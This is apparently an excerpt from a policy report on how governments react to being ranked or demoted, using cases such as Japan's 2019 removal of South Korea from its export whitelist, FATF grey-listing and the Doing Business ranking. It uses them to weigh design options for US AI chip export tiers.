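The most serious case began in October 2018, when South Korea's Supreme Court ordered the company now called Nippon Steel to compensate four Koreans for forced labour during the Second World War. Japan's government maintains that a 1965 treaty settled all such claims. The two governments argued for months without result.

On 1 July 2019 Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) announced that, from 4 July, exporters would need a separate licence for every shipment to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and screens. At the same time, the ministry proposed removing South Korea from its export whitelist of 27 countries. South Korea had been on the whitelist since 2004 and was the only Asian country on it.

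Japan's Cabinet approved South Korea's removal from the whitelist on 2 August, and it took effect on 28 August. The ministry also relabelled its country categories, making the 26 remaining whitelist countries Group A and putting South Korea in Group B. Taiwan and Singapore were lower still, in Group C, but no complaints from either were reported.

Exporters to Group B needed licences for more goods than before, though a company with approved internal checks could still get one licence for many shipments. South Korea's chipmakers kept their factories running. The threat to them came mainly from the controls on the three chemicals, because Japan supplied more than 90% of South Korea's imports of two of them.

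The South Korean public responded first, with a boycott of Japanese products that began in July:

- South Koreans made 5.6 million visits to Japan in 2019, down from 7.5 million in 2018. In August the number was 48% lower than a year earlier, and in September 58% lower.
- Japanese carmakers sold about 1,100 cars in South Korea in September, a fall of 60%.
- Japan's beer exports to South Korea, worth about 800 million yen in October 2018, fell to zero in October 2019.

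Japan's total exports to South Korea fell by about 13% in 2019, roughly twice as fast as its exports to the world. Part of this fall had causes other than the boycott, since the market for memory chips was already weak and South Korean factories were buying less equipment.

South Korea's government responded on 12 August by announcing that it would move Japan to a lower class in its own export rules. Ten days later it said it would end a 2016 agreement under which the two countries exchanged military secrets, chiefly about North Korea, without going through the United States.

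Officials in Seoul justified the second decision by arguing that Japan had removed South Korea from the whitelist on grounds of security and trust without showing evidence, and that this had changed the conditions for sharing secrets. The argument has some logic even for a government that doesn't care about rank, because it is odd to share intelligence with a partner that says it can't trust you with chemicals.

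American officials pressed South Korea hard to keep the agreement. On 22 November, hours before the agreement was due to expire, Seoul suspended its decision. The two countries came close to damaging their defences against North Korea but did not.

The two countries took more than three years to repair the damage. In March 2023 President Yoon Suk Yeol's government announced that a South Korean foundation would compensate the labourers. Within three weeks, Japan lifted the chemical controls, and South Korea withdrew its World Trade Organization complaint about them and fully restored the intelligence agreement. South Korea put Japan back in its top export class in April, and Japan returned South Korea to Group A on 21 July.

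Relations have stayed good enough for the two countries to plan for emergencies together. After their leaders met in May 2026, their trade ministries agreed to explore sharing oil products in a crisis and avoiding unnecessary export restrictions, according to a joint press release on energy and supply chains (METI, *エネルギー安全保障及びサプライチェーン強靭化に関する協力強化についての共同プレスリリース*, 2026).

### How much of the dispute was about the whitelist?

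South Korea gave the whitelist as its reason for its most damaging step, the decision on intelligence sharing. The timing fits, since that decision came 20 days after the Cabinet vote on the whitelist and seven weeks after the chemical controls. South Korea responded to the chemical controls separately, with a World Trade Organization complaint that left out the whitelist.

Taiwan's chipmakers bought the same kinds of material from Japan, and Japan put Taiwan in a lower class than South Korea's new one. If the paperwork had been the problem, Taiwan should have complained more loudly than South Korea. But Taiwan had never been on the whitelist and had no court case against Japanese companies.

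The boycott is much weaker evidence. Japan had announced both measures on the same day, and South Koreans started boycotting Japanese goods a month before Japan's Cabinet removed their country from the list. We can't tell how much of the boycott came from anger about the ranking, the chemical restrictions or the war. South Koreans could easily see all three as one insult, particularly after Prime Minister Shinzo Abe suggested that a country that broke its word on wartime labour would probably break it on export controls.

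The chemical controls better explain what South Korean companies did. The companies and their government invested in domestic suppliers, and by 2020 the country's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride, one of the three chemicals, had fallen by more than four-fifths from their 2018 level. A manufacturer would hedge this way after any threat to a vital material, whether or not a ranking came with it.

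The way the dispute ended suggests that South Korea's removal from the whitelist was not the root cause. South Korea first made a concession about the labourers, and the return of its rank and renewed cooperation followed within months. Even so, the removal seems to have spread the dispute to military intelligence, which had little to do with the court case or the chemicals. A demotion during a bitter quarrel can probably do this kind of damage, but we can't tell from this case what one would do between countries on good terms.

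### Romania loses a waiver before using it

Romania's case was much closer to a demotion without a quarrel, at least at first. In the year to September 2024, American officials refused 2.61% of Romanian visa applicants, according to Romania Insider's *US State Department announces Romania meets visa waiver requirements* (2024). The Biden administration admitted Romania to the visa waiver program on 9 January 2025, eleven days before leaving office.

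The new administration paused the process on 25 March, about a week before visa-free travel was due to start, and withdrew Romania's place on 2 May. The U.S. Department of Homeland Security's *DHS Announces the Rescission of Romania’s Designation into the Visa Waiver Program* (2025) attributed the decision to the administration's focus on border and immigration security. It mentioned "security concerns" without describing them. Romania Insider's *US eliminates Romania from Visa Waiver program* pointed out that the department said Romania could try again if it met the legal criteria, but did not say which one it had failed.

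If the theories of status are right, this should have offended Romania badly, because the country had met a published test and then lost its reward without a clear reason. Romanians could also suspect a political motive. Allies of President Donald Trump had attacked Romania for annulling a presidential election in December 2024, and the withdrawal came two days before Romanians voted in the rerun.

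They could also compare themselves with neighbouring Hungary. In 2023 the United States had limited Hungarians' travel permits to one year and one trip because it doubted the checks behind some Hungarian passports. It restored the normal two-year permits from 30 September 2025, according to the Embassy of Hungary in Washington's *DHS Removes Restrictions on Hungary’s Designation in the Visa Waiver Program*. Hungary's government was then one of Trump's closest allies in Europe.

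Yet Romania's Foreign Ministry said only that it had learned of the decision with regret. Dumitrescu reported in *US removed Romania from Visa Waiver due to organized crime* that the foreign minister, Emil Hurezeanu, went further and justified the decision by citing organised crime and a high refusal rate. The claim of a high refusal rate contradicted the 2.61% figure, and a minister who wanted to stir up resentment would be unlikely to have defended Washington's decision.

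Romania is still seeking a visa waiver. In July 2026 its interim foreign minister, Oana Țoiu, called the waiver "a priority in the bilateral relationship", according to Dumitrescu's *Romania’s acceptance into Visa Waiver program depends on Trump admin* (2026). She said the timing depended on political talks, the Trump administration and reducing the visa refusal rate. Her last point implies that the rate had gone back up, in which case Romania would no longer meet the limit it once met.

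In September Romania's ambassador in Washington, Andrei Muraru, said he didn't expect visa-free travel while Trump was president (Dinu, *Vor ridica SUA vizele pentru români în mandatul lui Trump?*, 2026). He also said the United States had deported almost 4,500 Romanians since Trump took office. Romania therefore seems to have kept taking back its citizens, a form of cooperation that the visa waiver programme requires and this administration values.

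Romanians can also believe that the decision wasn't aimed at them. Dana Bucin, a lawyer whom Ungureanu interviewed for *„Politica Americii este să închidă ușile”* (2026), sees Romania's exclusion as part of an American policy of making entry harder for people from every country. This explanation is less humiliating for a government than being singled out by Washington, but it becomes less convincing each time another country gets better terms.

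Security is the most likely reason for Romania's mild reaction. The country borders Ukraine and hosts American troops, so starting a dispute with the United States over tourist visas would have been reckless. As in Poland's case, the government's calm doesn't rule out a good deal of private annoyance.

### A list that South Korea was not supposed to see

In early January 2025 the US Department of Energy added South Korea to its list of "sensitive" countries, whose citizens face extra checks before they visit the department's laboratories. South Korea's government learned of this about two months later and was caught off guard. An official in Seoul explained in The Korea Times' *DOE chief says 'sensitive' country issue will not undermine Korea-US cooperation* (2025) that the list was meant to be restricted. The ranking therefore became public by accident, and nobody had prepared an explanation.

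The practical change was small. From 15 April, South Korean researchers had to submit documents and get approval at least 45 days before visiting certain sites, according to The Korea Times' *Korea fails to reverse US 'sensitive country' listing taking effect Tuesday* (2025). On the day the listing took effect, a foreign ministry official said no researcher had complained. The department had put South Korea in the lowest category of the list and said it had added no new restrictions since (*Biden gov't added Korea to lowest 'sensitive country list' category*, The Korea Times, 2025).

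Being grouped with the other countries on the list embarrassed South Korea more than the paperwork did. *S. Korea, US show divergence on 'sensitive country' label* (The Korea Times, 2025) reports that the list already had 25 countries, including China, Russia and Iran, and that South Korea became the only one with a mutual defence treaty with the United States. Joseph Yun, the acting American ambassador, insisted that the listing was "not a big deal", but officials in Seoul considered it serious enough to cause a diplomatic rift.

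Some of their worry was about the future. Jun Bong-geun, a retired professor at South Korea's diplomatic academy, told the newspaper that the label could become a basis for further limits or even sanctions. The country had been on the list before, from 1981 to 1994, and an expert quoted by The Korea Times (2025) admitted that it was unclear why it was listed or why it was removed. Officials who remember that earlier listing have reason to object early.

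Washington's explanations did not help much. Yun said South Koreans had mishandled sensitive information at the laboratories, which had received more than 2,000 South Korean visitors the previous year. He gave no details, though the department had earlier reported firing a contractor who tried to board a flight to South Korea with reactor design software, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US official says South Korea’s watchlist status due to mishandling* (2025). Many people in Seoul suspected the real reason was their country's debate about building nuclear weapons. Davenport (2025), in *U.S. Supports South Korean Enrichment, Reprocessing*, likewise describes "sensitive country" as a term for states that pose a proliferation risk.

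South Korea responded by lobbying against the listing. Its industry minister flew to Washington and met the energy secretary on 20 March, and officials from three ministries tried without success to get the listing withdrawn or postponed before it took effect. An opposition lawmaker then called the listing a "serious diplomatic blunder" and criticised South Korea's foreign ministry for responding late, so at least some of the public blame fell on the country's own government.

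Nuclear cooperation, the field the list covered, has grown since then. After the November 2025 promise on enrichment, the two governments announced in September 2026 that they would jointly build nuclear power plants. The projects are part of a package described in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Korea and the United States Announce Historic Strategic Investment Projects* (2026). A month later, the American official whom Park quotes described the conditions on technology exported to South Korean partners as standard export controls.

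None of this required Washington to take South Korea off the list. Because the list is a restricted document, officials in Seoul weren't sure in 2025 that the department would announce a removal. The insult of being listed was widely reported, so an unannounced removal may do little to repair the country's standing.

### Exclusion and demotion compared

| Case | Type of change | Material loss | Reaction | Effect on cooperation |
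|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poland and US visas, to 2019 | Long exclusion | Fees, interviews and refused trips | Steady complaints | No clear fall |
| Five EU members and US visas, from 2014 | Long exclusion | The same | Formal demand for retaliation | None; the Commission declined to retaliate |
| Romania and Bulgaria and Canadian visas, to 2017 | Long exclusion | Much the same | Refused to approve a trade agreement | Withheld until Canada promised to drop the visas |
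| Czech Republic and Canadian visas, 2009–2013 | Demotion | Much the same | Recalled ambassador, threatened the trade agreement | Diplomatic friction |
| South Korea and Japan's whitelist, 2019–2023 | Demotion | More licences, with separate controls on three chemicals | Boycott, lower export class for Japan, notice to end intelligence pact | Fell in trade, nearly fell in intelligence |
| Romania and US visas, 2025 | Demotion before the benefit began | Visa-free travel it was about to get | Regret and further requests | No visible fall |
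| South Korea and the "sensitive" list, 2025 | Demotion | Paperwork for laboratory visits | Lobbying | No visible fall |

Demotion produced faster reactions than long-standing exclusion. The Czech Republic recalled its ambassador within days, and South Korea sent a minister to Washington over a 45-day form. Poland complained about its exclusion for many years but did nothing so abrupt. Governments that have always been outside a list presumably get used to it and have no new loss to explain to voters.

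However, countries that reacted faster did not reliably cooperate less. Two of the four demotions led to no visible fall in cooperation, while Romania and Bulgaria, which were still waiting to be admitted, held up one of the EU's largest trade agreements. Seven cases are also too few to say much about averages, and all seven made the news, unlike dozens of countries in Japan's classes.

South Korea's two demotions are the most informative pair because the same country reacted so differently to them. When Japan demoted it in 2019, South Korea lowered Japan's rank in return and threatened to stop sharing intelligence. When the United States put it on a list with Iran and Russia in 2025, it sent officials to negotiate. Its material loss was larger in 2019, and it was already angry with Japan about the labourers. In early 2025, its president had been impeached and an acting leader was in charge.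 But the plainest difference is that South Korea could risk offending Japan, while it depended on the United States for its defence.

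## When do public rankings lead states to cooperate more?

South Korean officials lobbied hard in 2025 to get their country off the "sensitive" list, but the US government had not told them what they could change to get it removed. Other rankings come with clearer instructions, and low-ranked governments often do much of what the ranking body wants. The best-studied example is a US report that has sorted countries into tiers since 2001 for their efforts against human trafficking.

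### Tiers for fighting human trafficking

The US State Department publishes its Trafficking in Persons Report every year, under a law Congress passed in 2000. The report grades governments on how hard they are trying to stop people from being exploited for forced labour or sex, not on how much of this exploitation happens in their territory. The first report rated 79 countries. By 2019 the department was rating 187, including the United States, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The State Department's Trafficking in Persons Report* (2019).

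Governments that meet the minimum standards in American law go into Tier 1. Those that fall short but are making significant efforts to meet them go into Tier 2, and those doing neither go into Tier 3. In 2004 the department added a watch list just above Tier 3, which works as a threat of downgrade. Since 2008, a country that would otherwise spend a third year in a row on the watch list drops to Tier 3 unless the US government grants a waiver.

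If low ranks mainly caused resentment, low-rated governments should have been the slowest to do what Washington asked. Kelley and Simmons (2015), in *Politics by Number*, tested something close to this. They recorded when each country made every form of trafficking a crime, with serious prison sentences, between 2000 and 2011. They then estimated how a country's rating affected its chance of passing such a law in any given year, if it had not already done so:

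| Rating in the previous year | Chance of passing the law, compared with unrated countries |
|---|---|
| Tier 1 | 2.6 to 3.4 times as high |
| Tier 2 | 1.7 to 1.9 times as high |
| Watch list | 4.6 to 4.9 times as high |
| Tier 3 | 7.2 to 8.2 times as high |

The ranges come from two versions of the analysis, and the Tier 2 figure could be due to chance in one of them. The countries with the worst ratings were the most likely to act. Even Tier 1 countries acted more often than unrated ones, perhaps to protect their good rating, much as Denmark works to keep its standing in Washington.

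Demotion also seemed to help, though slowly. In the year after a country first fell to the watch list or below, its chance of passing a law hardly changed, but by the third year it had doubled. An exporter that judged a tier list by the first few months of reactions would miss an effect like this.

Kelley and Simmons found little sign that American officials gave bad grades to countries that were about to act anyway, which could also explain the link between ratings and laws. Low-rated countries tended to be more corrupt and less democratic, which should have made them less likely to pass a law. The results also held when they left out EU countries, which had their own obligations to act. They accept that their statistics can't prove that the ratings caused the laws.

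A harder problem is separating the effect of a bad grade from the effect of the visits from American diplomats that come with it. *Scorecard Diplomacy and Reputation*, a chapter in Kelley's later book, describes how a government commission in Kazakhstan left trafficking off its list of priorities in 1999. After the country was placed in Tier 3 in 2001, worried senior officials were suddenly in much more contact with the US embassy. The ambassador at the time, Larry Napper, recalled that "it was really a reputational issue". But the officials were getting advice and private pressure as well as a public grade, so nobody can say how much the grade would have achieved alone.

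Money seems to explain less. Since 2004 a bad rating could in principle cost a country American aid, but the United States usually waived the penalty. Kelley and Simmons found that being in the report made a law more likely even in countries that received no American aid, and that countries which passed laws got no extra aid afterwards. This counts against both the view that governments care only about material loss and the resentment claim, because these governments apparently cared about their standing and cooperated more as a result. When Pakistan came off the watch list, its interior ministry boasted that the upgrade had "improved the stature of Pakistan before the world".

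However, the study counts laws, and a government can pass a law to please Washington and then prosecute hardly anyone. If a chip-exporting country's rankings had the same success, other countries would pass many new export control laws but could still carry out too few customs inspections.

### A blacklist that banks read

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), a group of about 40 members that includes most large economies, sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. The standards aren't legally binding, but FATF assessors rate how well each country meets them, and a country with too many failing ratings can be publicly listed if it doesn't improve in time. The FATF has regularly published two lists since February 2010. Most listed countries go on the one known as the grey list, which describes the problems each country needs to fix. The other, a much shorter blacklist,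 is for the worst cases, such as Iran and North Korea.

The political scientist Julia Morse studied whether FATF listing led countries to adopt strong laws against terrorist financing. About 20 countries had such laws in 2009, and more than 100 had them in 2015. Listed countries were eight times as likely as others to adopt one. After five years, nearly all listed countries had a strong law, compared with about a quarter of unlisted ones. Germany and Brazil, which were not listed, took longer to adopt one than many listed countries.

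Some of this difference comes from how the lists work. The FATF lists countries because their laws are weak and keeps them listed until they fix the problems, so a listed country has more to fix and is told exactly what to fix. This makes the result a weaker measure of shame's effect, but more useful to someone designing a ranking, because the specific tasks may be why the list works.

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, attributes compliance mostly to lost business. Regulators fine banks that fail to check risky customers, and banks use the FATF's lists to decide which customers are risky. A company in a listed country may then wait longer for payments and pay more for them, or lose its foreign bank. Morse calls this market enforcement and expects it where the assessor is credible and the ranked states compete for capital.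 In many listed countries, the local banking association raised the alarm and asked for tougher regulation, which bankers seldom do. Countries complied fastest where cross-border banking mattered most.

The amount of business that listed countries lose is less clear. Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, estimate that grey-listing cuts inflows of money by 1.3% to 2.6% of a country's quarterly GDP. They also find a sudden drop around the date of publication, which suggests that the public announcement has an effect beyond that of what banks already knew. But they acknowledge that earlier results were mixed and depended on which countries researchers included. For example, Morse linked listing to a fall of about 14% in cross-border bank lending, using the ten listed countries with complete data. With 135 countries in the sample, the fall shrinks to about 2% and could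 easily be due to chance.

Small losses would not show that shame made states act, because a finance minister who expects foreign banks to leave has a material reason to act even if they would have stayed. Fear of lost business probably explains most of the FATF's success, given who did the lobbying. The trafficking report is therefore better evidence that rank itself can improve cooperation.

The FATF's lists also cause financial losses that delisting doesn't fully reverse. Lagarda and Verastegui find that only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows come back after a country leaves the list, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have cut. AI tiers could have a similar problem if a low rank put investors off. A government could do everything Washington asked and move up, but by then a planned data centre might have gone to a neighbouring country.

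### Climbing the Doing Business ranking

From 2006 to 2020 the World Bank ranked nearly every country by how easy its regulations made it to run a business. A country rose if, for example, starting a company took fewer days or cost less. Leaders took the ranking seriously. Vladimir Putin set a target of moving Russia from 120th place to 20th by 2018, and King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia wanted his country in the top ten.

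In *The Power of Ranking*, Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019) tested whether publishing the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking changed what governments did. They compared four measures of how hard it was to start a business before and after the ranking came out in 2006. All four improved more afterward. When they accounted for improvement that was already under way, only two still showed a break in 2006, and the evidence for those was fairly weak. The immediate reductions were about 2% in the number of procedures and 5% in cost. The Bank had already been publishing the underlying data for several years, so some governments may have reacted before 2006.

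An experiment gives clearer evidence about why governments might care about rankings. Doshi and colleagues gave 150 American investment professionals the same economic facts about an unnamed emerging economy and asked how likely they would be to recommend investing there. Some were also told that it ranked 30th for ease of doing business, some that it ranked 130th, and some nothing about its rank. On a seven-point scale, those told it ranked 130th rated their likelihood of recommending it about one point lower than either of the other groups did. The other two groups' ratings did not differ significantly.

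A bad rank deterred investors, but a good one did little to attract them, at least on paper. Card and colleagues found a similar asymmetry among university staff who looked up their pay. If AI tiers work the same way, countries at the bottom lose more from publication than countries at the top gain.

Many governments learned to game the ranking. More than 50 had set up committees that used the Bank's indicators to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, these countries made 2.7 reforms a year and rose 11 places on average, while the others made 1.2 and fell 13. The countries with committees also climbed about one place per reform, nearly twice as far as the rest. They seem to have picked the reforms that raised their rank most, which were not necessarily the ones that helped businesses most.

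Doshi and colleagues cite a comparison of the Bank's legal indicators with surveys of firms, which found the two largely unrelated. In some countries that ranked low for construction permits, firms got their permits faster than in countries that ranked higher. A government could therefore rise in the ranking by rewriting its rules, without reducing the time firms wait for permits.

The World Bank (2021) closed the whole Doing Business project in September 2021, after staff reported irregularities in the data in June 2020. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), a report by an American law firm, examined improper changes to the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. According to CFO, the change to China's data raised it seven places, to 78th, while the Bank was negotiating with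 its members for more capital. Kristalina Georgieva, then a senior Bank official and later head of the International Monetary Fund, rejected the findings about her role, Devex reported in *World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*.

A government that writes laws to suit the test is at least doing something the ranking body asked for, but China's score rose because people inside the World Bank changed it. Once a ranking matters enough, a powerful country has a reason to pressure the people who compile it, and they may have a reason to give in. Washington would be tempted to adjust AI tiers in the same way, since it always wants other things from the countries it is ranking.

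### When criticism backfires

Research on human rights criticism is less encouraging. In *The Relational Politics of Shaming* (2018), Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten studied a United Nations procedure in which each country takes a turn receiving recommendations from the others and says which it accepts. Countries were more lenient towards their strategic partners, but when they did criticise a partner, it accepted their recommendations more often than nearly identical ones from countries with weaker ties. In her book *The Geopolitics of Shaming* (2023), Terman concludes that governments mostly condemn rivals, who are the least likely to listen.

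Most countries in the middle chip tier in 2025 were on good terms with Washington, so this evidence suggests they would have been fairly receptive. However, the evidence is about recommendations that friendly countries change something, and the chip tiers mostly just showed such countries their rank.

Jack Snyder, in *Backlash against Naming and Shaming* (2020), explains how criticism can make matters worse. People often hear an outsider's condemnation as contempt for their whole group, and local leaders who already opposed the reform can use the resulting anger to build a popular movement against it. This resembles Ward's account of how hardliners gain from a foreign snub. Snyder's account does not show how often such a backlash happens.

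In *Hostile Forces* (2022), Jamie Gruffydd-Jones argues that the Chinese Communist Party often publicises foreign criticism of its human rights record, rather than hiding it, when the critic is a rival such as the United States, because it can present the criticism as an attack on the nation. In his survey experiments, such criticism could make Chinese citizens more defensive of their country's record. A government can therefore publicise a low rank when it wants a quarrel and, if it controls the press, keep the rank out of the news when it doesn't.

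These findings are broadly consistent with the trafficking results, which average over many countries. Kelley and Simmons found that more repressive governments were more likely to get bad ratings and less likely to pass the law. Each step down a seven-point scale of civil liberties cut a country's chance of acting by roughly a fifth. The subject of the ranking also matters. Hardly any government defends human trafficking as part of its national culture or claims a right to it, so governments can comply without losing much pride. Export controls are more divisive, because enforcing them can mean turning away Chinese customers on Washington's behalf.

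### Five conditions, and how the 2025 chip tiers compare

The successful rankings share several features that human rights condemnations often lack. A country can find out which standard it failed, work to meet it, and be reassessed fairly soon. It also helps if people trust the assessor and if an upgrade brings some benefit. No study has varied these features one at a time, so their importance is a reasonable guess from a few cases.

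| Condition | Trafficking report | FATF lists | Doing Business | 2025 chip tiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known standard | Minimum standards in US law | Published standards and ratings | Days, costs and procedures | One vague sentence for the top tier |
| Remedy within the government's power | Pass and enforce laws | Fix the listed problems | Simplify the rules | A higher cap, but no stated way into the top tier |
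| Regular review | Every year | Several times a year | Every year | No announced timetable |
| Credible assessor | Influential, but accused of favouritism | Trusted by many banks | Trusted by many investors until the scandal | Well informed, but with interests of its own |
| Real reward | Mainly reputation | Easier banking | Hope of investment | Twice the chips, for countries that needed them |

The chip tiers offered the worst remedy, since Poland could get more chips but could not move to a better tier. Kazakhstan, which started in Tier 3 of the trafficking rankings, at least knew that it could move up. The South-East Asian governments listed in November 2026 also had a fairly obvious remedy, which was to catch smugglers.

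An assessor apparently doesn't have to be neutral for governments to respond to its grades. In 2015 human rights advocates accused the State Department of upgrading Malaysia to smooth the way for a trade agreement, and Cuba because relations were improving, according to Good Authority. Complaints like these came up nearly every year, yet governments kept responding. But the United States has a more obvious stake in chips, because its companies sell them and also compete with foreign AI developers. A government that suspects the grader of wanting it to stay behind has less reason to try to improve its grade.

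A material reward seems to be the least necessary of the five conditions, since countries rarely lost aid because of their trafficking ratings. That is good for a chip exporter, because Poland might have responded more to promotion to a better tier than to a doubled chip cap it didn't need.

If the chip tiers had lasted long enough to encourage cooperation, countries would probably have started with improvements that American officials could easily check, such as new control lists and signed assurances. Enforcement is harder to grade. By 2023 the FATF was trying to assess both whether countries had laws and whether those laws worked, but Morse reported that there was still no agreement on what an effective law looks like.

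## How could access tiers be designed to give less offence?

A government that exports AI chips could keep its controls but publish its criteria, tell other governments their rank before it reaches the news, or license data centres instead of ranking countries. No exporter has kept such a design in place long enough for anyone to measure resentment, so the evidence comes mostly from visa rules, nuclear suppliers and the trafficking report. Most of these changes would have a drawback for the exporter, usually delay or less bargaining power.

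### Criteria, reviews and appeals

Published criteria with a route into the top tier are probably the most promising design, because a low-ranked government could work towards a better rank instead of only protesting. They would also settle some disputes, such as the one over Portugal. ECO News named Portugal's closeness to China as the obstacle to a better rank, but Diane Rinaldo, a former US telecoms official, argued in The Washington Times (2025) that Portugal had banned the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE from its networks and rejected Chinese infrastructure financing. Anyone could have checked whether Portugal qualified if the criteria had been published.

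The most detailed proposal of this kind is *The AI Diffusion Framework*, which the Washington think tank CSIS published before the Trump administration dropped the 2025 rule. It called for clear requirements for moving up a tier or, failing that, a new "Tier 2A" for countries that had large AI investments at risk and agreed to enforce export controls more strictly. These countries would get higher caps and quicker approval for their companies.

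CSIS also suggested revising the caps every year, because newer chips would use them up faster. It calculated that an allowance of 50,000 H100 chips would cover only about 13,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. To let a country import 50,000 GB300s, Washington would have to nearly quadruple the computing power it allowed, and smugglers could then divert more computing power.

Tier 2A would have done little for Poland. By CSIS's count, only four middle-tier countries, including Malaysia and India, planned more than a gigawatt of data centres. Those countries could have moved up, leaving Poland with more countries above it than before. CSIS expected Poland and the Baltic states to feel slighted, "and bitterly so", but designed Tier 2A for the countries with the most computing power to lose. To satisfy an ally like Poland, an exporter would need to base its criteria on conduct, such as how well a government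 polices resale, rather than on the size of a country's data centres.

Criteria also limit the exporter's discretion. If Malaysia met them, Washington could no longer withhold a higher tier to win a trade concession. Governments might also work on their scores and neglect enforcement, as some did with the World Bank's business ranking.

A fixed review date makes a low rank temporary. An expiry date is stronger, because the rank lapses unless officials find new reasons to renew it. But data centres take years to plan and pay for, and investors may dislike a rank that could change every six months. The exporting country could reassure them by allowing promotion at any review but demotion only after a long warning.

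An appeals process would let a government see the case against it and respond, ideally to officials who had not drawn up the list. There is little evidence that this helps. The closest example to an appeal was South Korea's lobbying over the "sensitive" list, which failed. Appeals are also hard to run when the case rests on intelligence, because the exporting country would have to show its evidence to the government it suspects or ask that government to trust a summary.

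### Consultation and advance notice

In both of its rules that named countries, BIS invited public comment only after the rule had taken legal effect. The 2025 rule took effect on 13 January, and BIS accepted comments until 15 May, the day exporters had to start complying. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS filed the second rule on 16 November 2026 and put it into force on 19 November, with comments open until 19 January 2027.

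Earlier consultation would address Poland's complaint, and the nuclear suppliers' talks of 2011 offer some evidence that it helps. Brazil and Turkey took part and accepted new criteria after small wording changes, while India, which had no part in the talks, protested publicly. Consultation may not fully explain the difference, because the criteria also ruled out India but not Brazil.

Consultation takes time, during which buyers can stockpile and companies can lobby. Drafts also leak. The Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft rule on global chip exports in late February 2026, and Bloomberg had reported its contents by 5 March.

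A narrower step is to warn one government privately that it will drop a class in, say, 90 days unless it fixes named problems. The watch list in the trafficking report works much like this, although it is public. A private warning gives a minister time to act before the opposition hears about it. The November 2026 rule gave existing data centres with large Chinese customers 90 days, but gave the five listed countries only three days, unless American officials had told them earlier.

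A smuggler who hears of the warning might ship as much as possible before the deadline. The exporter could limit this by capping monthly shipments at the recent average until the 90 days are over, but honest buyers would then face a restriction before anyone had decided against their country.

### Neighbours, strangers and names

A middle tier for every country that is neither a close ally nor an adversary groups very different countries together. CSIS pointed out that India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland shared a class with Yemen. An exporter could put partners such as India in a separate class with the same cap, without weakening security. South Korea's embarrassment at sharing a list with Iran and Russia suggests that some governments would welcome this.

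Each additional tier creates another boundary, and some country will sit just below it while a peer sits above. If governments compare themselves mainly with their neighbours, the number of tiers matters less than whether a boundary separates neighbours.

Treating the EU as one unit would remove the boundary that caused most of the trouble in 2025. But the EU's controls would then be only as strong as those of its least careful member, because each member enforces the shared list of controlled goods separately. CSIS said that some Eastern European countries that were officially close partners had been flagged as diversion risks, but it gave no figures for individual EU members. Washington could also no longer reward one member for doing better than the others.

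Neutral names are easy to adopt but seem to achieve very little. The 2025 rule already used them in its legal text, which AGORA reproduces and where the top tier appears as "destinations listed in paragraph (a) of supplement no. 5". But the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release announcing the rule called the same countries "a set of allies and partners", which left other allies to wonder about their own status. By May, Rinaldo was describing the three classes as "allies, others and adversaries". Japan's trade ministry gave its export classes plain letters in 2019, but South Korea still objected to being in Group B. If wording helps, it is more likely to do so by describing the restriction ("a licence is necessary above 50,000 chips") than the character of the country.

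### Licensing sites, orders and members

An exporter can avoid ranking countries by judging each data centre or company on its own security. The US government did something similar in June 2026, when it readmitted users to Mythos 5. Reddie (2026) explained in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the Commerce Secretary's letter dropped the licence requirement for organisations named in an annex, including their foreign employees. The half of the November 2026 rule that covers computing power for Chinese companies applies to data centres in every country.

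Site licensing is slow and labour-intensive, which favours big companies. Under the 2025 rule, a cloud company that wanted one approval for all its foreign sites had to meet 19 requirements, by CSIS's count, including secure transport and staff vetting. Large American firms already had people for this work, but a Portuguese start-up probably did not. The exporting country also loses leverage over other governments, because a well-run data centre would get its licence even if its host country caught no smugglers.

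The conditions can also reintroduce nationality, as they did in both American rules, which treated companies differently according to where they were headquartered. A Polish company that fails a test because it is Polish can easily work out where Poland ranks.

The draft rule of early 2026 set thresholds by size of order, which apply to rich and poor buyers alike. It would have required American approval for exports of AI chips to anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). Republic World (2026), drawing on a document that Reuters had seen, reported that foreign firms wanting up to 100,000 chips would have needed assurances from their governments. It also reported that for exports of 200,000 or more, the United States was considering whether to demand security guarantees or investment in American data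 centres.

Under that draft, Denmark and Estonia would have faced the same conditions for the same order. But the 18 countries that had expected unlimited access in January 2025 would have lost it. The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March without giving a reason. *US Withdraws Plan to Further Burden Close Allies Wanting AI Chips* (Reuters, 2026) suggests in its subtitle that the draft was too burdensome for allies. Giving every country the lower level of access may please those that ranked low, but it takes access away from the exporter's closest allies, which have more influence in Washington.

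Buyers can also split a large order into small ones. The November 2026 rule deals with this by counting linked data centres together, so Morrison Foerster advised companies with several sites to consider whether to separate their Chinese customers from the rest.

In a club, a government chooses whether to accept the duties that come with access, so staying outside need not be humiliating. India's quick entry into Pax Silica is consistent with this. But Singapore still appeared on the November 2026 list of diversion risks despite being a founding member. Membership will reassure governments only if it brings some protection, such as private notice before the exporter lists a member.

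For that protection, Woodward and Rogoyski advise dependent states to seek the sort of standing assurances that governments already use for energy and defence supplies: published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand, exceptions for allies, and remedies. Such promises would slow an exporter down in an emergency. Strict duties for club members would keep out some useful countries, while loose duties would admit countries that do little enforcement, and expelling a member later would be a very public demotion. An exemption for one named country is quicker to arrange than a club, but Pakistan still complains about the waiver given to India.

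### Should the list be secret?

An exporter worried about publicly insulting other countries could keep its list private. A low rank should harm a country's status less if nobody else knows about it, and the country's government can make concessions without looking weak to its voters. Publishing the reason for a rank can also reveal how the exporter learned about a smuggling route.

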